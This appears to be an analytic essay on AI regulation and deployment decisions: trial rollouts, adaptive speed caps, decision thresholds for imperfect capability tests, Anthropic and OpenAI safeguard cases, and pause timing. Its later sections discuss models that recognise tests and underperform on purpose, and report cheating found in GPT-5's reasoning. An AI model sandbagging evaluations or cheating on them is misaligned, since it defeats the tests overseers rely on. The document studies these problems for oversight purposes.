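*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that early users are the most informative. A developer can first release a system to a limited group, and as the group grows, the chance of a clear answer rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose this chance equals the square root of the share of people in the trial. A trial with 1% of people then has a 10% chance of giving a clear answer, and one with 25% has a 50% chance.

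With this assumption, the best choice in Gans's reversible example is no longer always full use or none. Full use is best up to a 33% chance of harm, and above that the best trial gradually shrinks as the chance rises. It covers 20% of people at 40% and 5% at 50%. In Gans's version, no use is best at either probability. A small trial can therefore be worthwhile for a system that is as likely as not to be harmful, provided the trial itself cannot do great or lasting damage.

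Developers may choose a larger trial than is best for society, or skip the trial altogether. The usual remedy is to make them pay for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if developers and regulators agree about the risk, but fails if developers are more optimistic than regulators. Suppose a system would bring $50 million of benefits, all to its developer, and might do $1 billion of harm. A developer who is liable for all the harm but puts its chance at 2% expects to pay $20 million, and so releases the system. A regulator who puts the chance at 10% expects $100 million of harm, and so a net loss to society of $50 million.

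In principle, a tax could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate its worries if that lowers its tax. The paper's solution is for the regulator to limit the number of users in a first stage, look at the results, and then approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator can do this without knowing the developer's beliefs. In the 2025 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues add that this policy still works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, whereas liability for actual harm does not.

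Limited releases already happen. In 2015, the British financial regulator began to let companies test products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. In April 2026, Anthropic gave restricted access to its AI system Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this release as the kind of trial their model predicts.

The proof that this policy is optimal uses the regulator's beliefs to calculate social welfare. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, a compulsory trial delays a useful system. The main version of the model also assumes that a developer can withdraw the system after the trial, so it doesn't apply to systems whose weights are published.

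### A cap that moves with the evidence

For most kinds of AI, people learn both from use and from the passage of time. The better the evidence that would emerge without use, the less reason there is to expose people in order to learn. In the irreversible version of Gans's example, with a 20% chance of harm, the best first-period adoption is 69% if evidence comes only from use. It falls to 37% if researchers would also discover half of all real dangers by the second period without any use, and to zero if they would discover all of them.

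Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both sources of learning in a more general model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble, because it gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad.

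They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date. To set it, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, using only the evidence it can see and allowing for what it may learn later. The company is free to choose any scale up to the cap. Good news raises the next cap, and bad news can stop further scaling.

The cap guarantees that society gains at least as much on average as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company privately learns and however much risk it is willing to take. If the company stays below the cap, it has a reason to hold back, such as bad news or the hope of learning more before an irreversible step. Society is more cautious than the company, so it would hold back for the same reason. No other policy can guarantee more, since the company might know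 nothing that the regulator doesn't.

The guarantee applies to the average outcome, so a disaster can still happen under a well-chosen cap. The size of the guaranteed gain also depends on the regulator's evidence. A regulator that knows very little may have no better option than to allow almost nothing, which leaves the guaranteed gain close to zero. Government testing and reporting rules can raise it by giving the regulator better evidence.

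The cap is also time-consistent, which means the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would clearly be better from then on. This matters because companies may ignore a threat, such as a severe tax, if they expect the regulator to want to drop it later. Under the cap, nobody has to trust a promise, because the regulator would choose the same limit again on the current evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only policy with both this property and the full guarantee.

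Applying the idea to AI would be difficult. The model has one company and measures the technology on one scale, whereas real developers have rivals and can make their systems more capable in several ways. A cap on training computation, for instance, would not limit gains from using more computation at inference time. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would enforce them. They think, in hindsight, that the 2023 call to pause AI was premature.

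### Which source of evidence fits which danger

**Frequent small harms.** Use is usually the best source of evidence about fraud, bad advice or chatbots that flatter their users. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one case. For such harms, the government can run the kind of trial that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, then allow wider use quickly, as Gans recommends. For a harm that affects one user in 10 million, the trial would need 30 million users, which is close to a full release.

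Some common harms take time to appear, however many people use the system. Observing a million pupils using a chatbot for a month would not reveal what five years of use does to their education. Laboratory studies may also miss such effects. Gans points out that AI could at first make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage pupils, but later give them new ways to learn. In such cases, limited use for several years is more informative than a ban or a rapid release. The assumption that people can stop using the system also needs checking, because Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could give up chatbots even if the evidence showed harm.

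**Dangers that researchers can test in a laboratory.** Public use reveals little about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, because most users never try and those who do have reason to hide it. Researchers can measure such abilities before release, so Gans's laboratory case fits these dangers best. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has a strong reason to wait for the test results, because publication lowers the acceptable chance of harm from 25% to 15% in the example.

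Time produces this evidence only if somebody does the research. If nobody runs a test during a six-month delay, the delay has all the drawbacks of waiting without the benefits that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Laboratory results are also most useful when the system behaves the same way outside the laboratory, which is a reasonable assumption for a drug or a building material but less so for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

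Neither time nor wider use reveals much about a danger whose only sign is a rare disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a kind of AI is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a disaster in 2% of years. Five years without a disaster would lower the chance that it is dangerous only to 18%. If instead a dangerous system would do visible harm in half of all months, six months without visible harm would lower that chance from 20% to 0.4%.

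*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) analyses how this can mislead a company. Each step without a disaster makes the company slightly more optimistic, so it takes the next one, although society would want to stop on the same evidence. Under a tax proportional to the technology's scale, the possible loss to society has no limit. A fixed quota stops the process at a known point, and the regulator can raise the quota when it learns something itself.

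Gans's argument for speed is also weak here. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, learning from use raises the acceptable chance of harm only from 0.1% to 0.19%. Wider use may make a catastrophe more likely by giving more attackers access. That possibility, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave for future work, strengthens the case for a cap on use.

Evidence about the steps that lead to a disaster accumulates faster than evidence from the fact that no disaster has happened. Researchers can test whether a model has the abilities it would need to cause one, and developers can look for signs that it is starting to use them. Under an adaptive cap, the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face could have been a reason to stop scaling up until OpenAI understood their cause.

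## Deciding on imperfect test results

A test can suggest that a model has a dangerous capability without proving it, and it can miss a capability that the model has. The developer still has to decide whether to switch on a safeguard. How strong the evidence must be depends on how harmful it would be to use an unnecessary safeguard compared with leaving out a necessary one, so a result too weak for a scientific journal may be strong enough to justify a filter.

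### How much evidence is enough

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. If the developer switches the safeguard on, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that this is a false alarm. If the developer leaves it off, there is a probability of *p* that this is a miss. Switching it on is better when *p* × *C*(miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm), which rearranges to the signal-detection rule:

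*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability must exceed. If a false alarm costs *c* a month and a miss costs *H* − *c*, the threshold is *c*/*H*, as in the cost-loss rule, but here *p* comes from tests of a particular model as well as from a forecast.

Suppose the probability of danger before testing is 10%, a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 20. The bar for switching the safeguard on is then a 1/21 probability of danger, or about 4.8%, so the developer should switch it on unless a test lowers the probability below that bar. Whether a test can do that depends on its sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless models it clears. Both tests in the table have a specificity of 90%.

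| Sensitivity | Probability of danger after a positive result | After a negative result | Decision after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 2.4% | leave the safeguard off |
| 50% | 36% | 5.8% | switch it on anyway |

The 2.4% comes from Bayes' rule. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the better test misses 20 of them. It also clears 810 of the 900 harmless ones, so 20 of the 830 models with a negative result are dangerous. The weaker test misses 50 dangerous models, so 50 of the 860 models it clears are dangerous.

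A developer who restricts every model without testing has an expected cost of 0.9. Following the better test lowers this to 0.49, but following the weaker one raises it to 1.09. With these costs, a test with 90% specificity is useful only if it catches more than about 60% of dangerous models.

### Where to set the pass mark

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that counts as positive. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, works out the best pass mark for a regulator who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors. The regulator should act on any score whose likelihood ratio exceeds

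(1 − *p*) / *p* × *C*(false alarm) / *C*(miss),

where *p* is the probability before the test. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often dangerous models get that score than harmless ones do. In the example, the formula gives 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. The regulator should therefore act even on a score that is twice as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones.

The next table applies this to tests of different quality, assuming scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The separation is the gap between the two average scores, in standard deviations.

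| Separation | Chance that a dangerous model outscores a harmless one | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 27% | 92% |
| 1 | 76% | 62% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 56% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As the test gets worse, the best pass mark falls, until the regulator restricts almost every model whatever its score. Scientific convention, by contrast, is usually to fix the false-alarm rate at 5%. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The precautionary principle as a heuristic patch*, consider this unsuitable for policy because it ignores the costs of error. With a separation of 1, a regulator following that convention would catch only 26% of dangerous models. The expected cost would be 1.53, compared with 0.75 for the best pass mark and 0.9 for restricting every model without testing.

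Kaivanto interprets the precautionary principle of the Rio Declaration as the extreme case in the last row, where the costs are so lopsided and the science so weak that no likely result would change the decision. The "innovation principle" that industry groups promote in the EU is the opposite extreme, where a false alarm is so much worse than a miss that the regulator should allow the technology without waiting for better science. On this reading, the two principles are compatible because they apply to cases with different costs. Versions that treat one kind of harm as infinitely bad do conflict, since they allow no trade-off.

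How much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify calling a safeguard precautionary depends heavily on the test. In the illustrations, Kaivanto counts a case as extreme when the regulator would act on at least about 99.6% of results. With a 10% chance of danger, a miss would have to be about 16 times as bad as a false alarm to meet that threshold if the test's separation is 0.2, 210 times as bad if it is 1, and more than 13,000 times as bad if it is 2. The label therefore partly reflects how poor the tests are, and better tests make it harder to justify.

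Between the extremes, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. This goes further than the decision model, which covers a single decision and includes no harm from delay unless someone adds it to the error costs. Strictly, the model implies that in the middle range the regulator should follow the test result. Kaivanto also doubts that anyone can list the error costs of a general-purpose AI model, whose uses are open-ended. This is a serious problem when deciding whether to allow the whole AI model, but less so for a filter on questions about pathogens, where the costs of both kinds of error are easier to describe.

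### Testing month after month

Developers test repeatedly, and a model that was safe in March may have a dangerous successor by June. Shiryaev's quickest-detection problem covers this situation. Let *τ* be the date of the alarm, *T* the crossing date and *d* the cost of a month's delay, with the cost of a false alarm set at 1. The observer chooses when to raise the alarm so as to minimise

*P*(*τ* < *T*) + *d* × E[max(*τ* − *T*, 0)].

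The first term is the chance of a false alarm, and the second is the expected cost of being late.

If the chance of a crossing is the same each month, the observer can discard the individual test results and keep only the running probability that the crossing has happened. This probability summarizes all the evidence the results provide about the current state, and what happens next depends only on that state.

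The best rule is then to raise the alarm once this probability reaches a bar. Raising the alarm now has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, a straight line that falls to zero when the crossing is certain. The expected cost of any fixed plan for waiting is also a straight line in *p*. The observer picks the plan with the lowest expected cost at each *p*, and the lowest of many straight lines forms a curve that never bends upward. Such a curve can lie above the alarm line only along a single unbroken stretch. That stretch includes *p* = 1, where the expected cost of waiting is at least one month's delay and that of the alarm is zero. At *p* = 0 an alarm would certainly be false, so the curve starts below the line if waiting has an expected cost below 1 there. The curve then meets the line only once, and the bar is the value of *p* at that point.

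To see how the bar changes, suppose there is a 2% chance of a crossing each month, and a monthly test catches half of all crossings and never gives a false positive.

| Cost of a month's delay (false alarm = 1) | Bar with the monthly test | Bar without any test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |

Without a test, the observer should act when the expected harm from another month's delay, *d* × *p*, exceeds the 2% × (1 − *p*) chance that the crossing happens that month, so that an alarm would no longer be false. A test raises the *p* needed to justify acting, because next month's result may settle the question. When a month's delay does twice as much harm as a false alarm, waiting for that result is no longer worthwhile, and the observer should act after the first month even if the test is negative.

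In Shiryaev's problem, an alarm is final, and a false one carries the same penalty however long it lasts. By contrast, a filter that a developer can switch on and off carries a penalty for each month it is on. If switching itself carries no penalty, the developer can apply the signal-detection rule again every month, and the prospect of a better test next month is no reason to leave the filter off now. The higher thresholds in the table suit decisions that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling a model.

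Repeated tests also help less if they share a weakness. In the first example, two independent negative results from the 50% test would lower the probability of danger to 3.3%, below the 4.8% bar. If the second test is wrong about exactly the same models as the first, the probability stays at 5.8% and the safeguard should still be imposed.

### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tests for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and kept the older protections, so Anthropic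 still used the test results to decide which models to restrict.

Anthropic limited false refusals and extra computing by aiming the filters only at biological weapons at first and by offering exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It also made the model's weights harder to steal through measures that mainly burden its own staff, such as requiring two people to authorise certain actions and limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

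Anthropic said it acted because it could not rule out the need for the protections. Taken literally, that standard is too weak to guide a decision, because a developer can hardly ever rule out a danger completely. Publishing a probability would have let outsiders check the reasoning. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, even a 5% chance that the protections were needed was enough to justify them, and the evidence Anthropic described makes a 5% chance easy to believe.

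Nine months later, Anthropic still did not have a clear answer. Its post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A positive result would still be useful, since a newer model is unlikely to be less capable, but a negative one would be little evidence about the newer model.

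Anthropic did learn that the protections were feasible, at what it called reasonable costs to the company, but also that they had been incomplete. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If gaps meant the safeguard in the example stopped only half the harm, the bar would rise from 4.8% to 9.5%, just under the 10% probability of danger.

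### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this and described the rating as a precaution. A month earlier, it had said that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards.

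In response to the rating, OpenAI added monitors that check conversations for dangerous biology and procedures for acting against users who seek it. It also trained the model to withhold detailed steps for work with both peaceful and harmful uses. That restriction burdened legitimate biologists too, who need such detail when an experiment fails.

Later evidence did not settle whether the rating was right. Results differ across studies of how much AI models help people with laboratory work, and even a trial that finds little benefit might not justify removing the safeguards. If the trial's sensitivity were 50%, like that of the weaker test in the first example, a negative result would still leave the probability above the bar.

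### Anthropic's research threshold

The third decision concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that a developer can meet Anthropic's threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

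On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended investor prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

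The stated reason for relying on expectations is that much of the evidence comes late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished. An earlier version of the prospectus warned that Anthropic might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and an addition on 2 November said this had already happened.

A delay in the data can change the decision. Suppose the latest figures are three months old and imply a 3% chance that the crossing had happened by then. If the chance of a crossing has been 2% a month since, the probability today is 8.7%. A company whose bar for acting is 4.8% should therefore act, even though the 3% implied by the old figures is below its bar.

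In May 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The risk report relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

METR's second criticism concerned the next report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed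 that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

The signal-detection rule strengthens METR's complaint. When a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, a crossing can warrant action even if the factor is more likely to be below 2 than above it. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the true factor has an 80% chance of lying between 1.5 and 2.6. The chance that it exceeds 2 is then 47%. With a best estimate of 1.8 and the same relative error, the chance is still 31%. In either case, researchers could reasonably judge that the factor is probably below 2, even though the chance that it exceeds 2 is far above a 4.8% threshold.

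By November there was more evidence of acceleration, but it was imprecise. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

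It is hard to say how much of a burden Anthropic accepted by declaring the threshold met. Its policy includes plans to keep records of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its systems more thoroughly. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In November it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied. A company can easily declare a threshold met when doing so commits it to little, and a prospectus gives it a legal reason to disclose risks generously.

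It is too early to tell whether the expectation was right, and outsiders will struggle to check it. The prospectus does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner adds that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Acting on expectations makes sense when the data arrive late, but it requires the public to trust forecasts that only the company and its evaluator have seen.

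### Alarms that lose their force

A low bar produces many false alarms, and people may stop listening. One can include this effect in the cost of a false alarm. In the first example, raising that cost from 1 to 2 moves the bar from 4.8% to 9.1%, so a probability of 10% still justifies acting. Raising it to 3 moves the bar to 13%, so the developer should wait for a positive test.

The objection applies much more to warnings than to filters. A filter blocks a dangerous answer whether or not anyone believes the model is dangerous, while a warning works only if people respond to it. With ASL-3, for example, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Some companies adopted similar filters for biology, but Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty had left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

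A developer can therefore use two standards of evidence. Weaker evidence can justify adding an inexpensive filter to its own model, which it can do without much publicity. It needs stronger evidence to call for every company to accept a burdensome restriction, because a false alarm would do more harm and others have to be convinced. If a company presents every precaution as a discovery of danger, each one that proves unnecessary makes its next call for restrictions less persuasive.

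### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect a test might hide its abilities, which would lower the test's sensitivity. Suppose the better test in the first example catches 80% of dangerous models that show their full abilities and none of those that hide them. If more than about a quarter of dangerous models hide their abilities, a negative result no longer brings the probability that a model is dangerous below 4.8%, and the safeguard should stay on. Repeating the test would not help, because the same models would hide their abilities again.

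Positive results are less affected by this problem because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks, though it can cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also revealed many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Reading the reasoning is useful because it can fail in different ways from the test itself, but it depends on the model writing down what it is really doing.

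A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and evidence of recognition is only weak evidence of underperformance. But developers do not know how common either is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

If a test is worthless, the decision depends only on the costs and on what people believed beforehand, so distrust of tests does not automatically favour the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard is justified when the chance of danger is above 4.8%. Whatever a worthless test shows, someone who starts at a 10% chance of danger will want the safeguard, and someone who starts at 3% will not. If they both trusted a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, both should impose the safeguard only after a positive result. Kaivanto expects the public to split into opposing camps in the same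 way if people stop trusting the science of AI risk.

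## When in development a slowdown is worth most

A developer that doubts its test results can slow down to give researchers more time to make the next model safe. But if the delay outlasts its lead, a less careful rival may reach the dangerous capability first. Because it can delay for only a limited time, the developer has to choose when in development to slow down.

Little time is available for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

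### State risk and step risk

Slowing down can raise the risk of a catastrophe as well as lower it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous system exists, because the system has more time to do harm. Step risk comes with each advance, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet.

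Suppose that running today's model carries a state risk of 0.2% a month, and training its successor carries a one-time step risk of 3%. If the successor comes in six months, the total risk is about 4.2%. If it comes in twelve, the total rises to 5.4%, because the state risk lasts twice as long. The extra six months are worthwhile only if safety researchers use them to cut the step risk by more than two fifths.

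Gan combines the two kinds of risk in one formula:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × *e*^(−*K*).

Here *K* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. During a complete pause the pace is zero, so only the state hazard remains. If researchers learn nothing, *K* stays the same and a slowdown only adds months of state hazard. In Gan's main scenario, a limit on research computing that stretches 18 months of development to 30 would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

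A complete pause can help even if researchers learn nothing, as long as computing power keeps growing. The developer resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. In the same scenario, this effect lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points for a 12-month pause at the start. But the result assumes that a fast advance is no riskier than a slow one. If moving faster makes each step more dangerous, the rapid progress after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

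### Moving fast, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old from then on and live about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching today raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, so *x* must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

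The next model allows for waiting while safety work reduces the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m* be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1 in 40, or 2.5%), and *n* the chance after it (1 in 1,400, or 0.07%). Waiting another year lowers the chance of catastrophe by *rp*. It also loses the people who die during that year and would have survived a launch, a share of *m*(1 − *p*). Those who wait still live through the year, which is worth *n* of a 1,400-year life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

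*p* × (*r* + *m*) > *m* − *n*.

The table shows how long to wait under this rule.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

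The longest delays are justified when the risk of launching is high and falls gradually. If safety work reduces the risk quickly, the launch is soon safe enough, and waiting is usually pointless when progress is very slow.

These results depend on how people value the future. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, because the distant centuries of extra life then matter less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait is zero again.

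Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom's fuller model splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, researchers have only weaker systems to study, and safety improves at a moderate rate. The second begins when a developer has a system with the full capability but has not yet deployed it. Researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects safety progress in this phase to be very fast for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that.

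Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, then falls at a yearly rate of 90% for four months, 50% for the next year and 10% afterwards. The risk is 9.3% after four months and 4.6% after sixteen. Under the rule above, the best time to launch is at sixteen months, because after that the risk falls too slowly to make up for the deaths during the wait.

The same numbers show why Bostrom would often hurry through the first phase. Reaching the second phase a year sooner gives up a year of 10% progress, which raises the final risk from 4.6% to 5.2%. In exchange, the 2.5% of people who would have died during that year live to see the launch. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

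A 16-month pause is longer than any lead that Amodei describes, so a company could not safely take all of it alone. But the first four months remove 10.7 percentage points of risk, while the next twelve remove only 4.6. A company with a four-month lead could therefore get most of the benefit if it still had the whole lead when the system was ready.

Bostrom prefers this kind of pause, in which the leader uses up its lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government ban or an international treaty could last longer, but it could push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. If a pause comes too early, people may dismiss it as a false alarm. He also models safety tests during the pause and finds that launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones does better than any fixed delay.

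### What Bostrom's model leaves out

The model counts only people who are already alive, so it measures extinction by the years they would lose and leaves out future generations. In the example above, hurrying through the first phase would stop being worthwhile if society counted the loss of all future generations as five times as bad as the loss of everyone alive. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right for someone who counts future people equally, if the delays made extinction less likely.

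A reader's comment, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”*, illustrates the problem with two deals. One has some probability of killing everyone, and the other is sure to kill that same fraction of the population. The two count as equal in the model, but only the first can end humanity.

Bostrom explains in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse future generations as well, but left them out to keep the paper short. In the discussion that followed, he defended this narrower view only as one part of a fuller moral view, and added that governments in practice spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. That is a fair defence, but it means the analysis is incomplete, so nobody can take a launch date for society directly from its tables.

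Another objection is that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face over ten years. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results in effect assume that it won't happen. He replied to critics that progress against ageing has been slow. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which would be a further reason to pause late.

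The model also overstates how many people die during a short delay. It gives everybody a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people's deaths are decades away, and a delay of a year or two would do them little harm. With the lower figure, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk falls to 6%, instead of 19%. The gain from hurrying through the first phase also nearly disappears, because hurrying saves 0.75% of people but adds about half a percentage point of risk.

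### How risk aversion changes the answer

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by using estimates from health economics to value each extra year of life less than the last, which makes the best delays somewhat longer. The adjustment is mild, however. If people were certain to live 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall only from 97% to 93%. Someone who values 1,400 years just three times as much as 40 should accept no more than 67%.

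In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies how long a society should run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes worth less to people as they get richer.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and that a year of life is initially worth six years' income. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' income (10% divided by 1%), because beyond that point the risk of another year outweighs the growth. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which is a risk aversion of 1, society reaches that point after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, extra income loses its value faster, so society should stop after four and a half years,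 with a total risk of 4%.

Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk from AI if it lengthens their lives than if it only makes them richer, because extra years of life keep more of their value than extra income does as people gain more of each. The case for a large gamble on AI therefore relies mainly on the hope of much longer lives.

### Learning first

Gan treats the lead over the rival as a fixed limit and asks what a regulator can promise within it. The regulator promises that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

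The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The hazard of catastrophe is at most 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies. A month of safety research, using the usual 5% of a company's computing power, reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

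Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes at least about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months (18 plus the 12 months of delay). If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and no plan can keep both promises.

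Gan describes a plan that comes close to this limit. The company first stops improving its models for 12 months and uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time. It can then follow its original path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

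At that lowest workable productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the plan's advantage, because the 75% is based on the higher, assumed productivity, and full speed would be even more dangerous if research were weaker. The plan gives up 13% of the value that customers would get from AI over five years, including all of it in the first two, because it leaves them no computing power until month 30.

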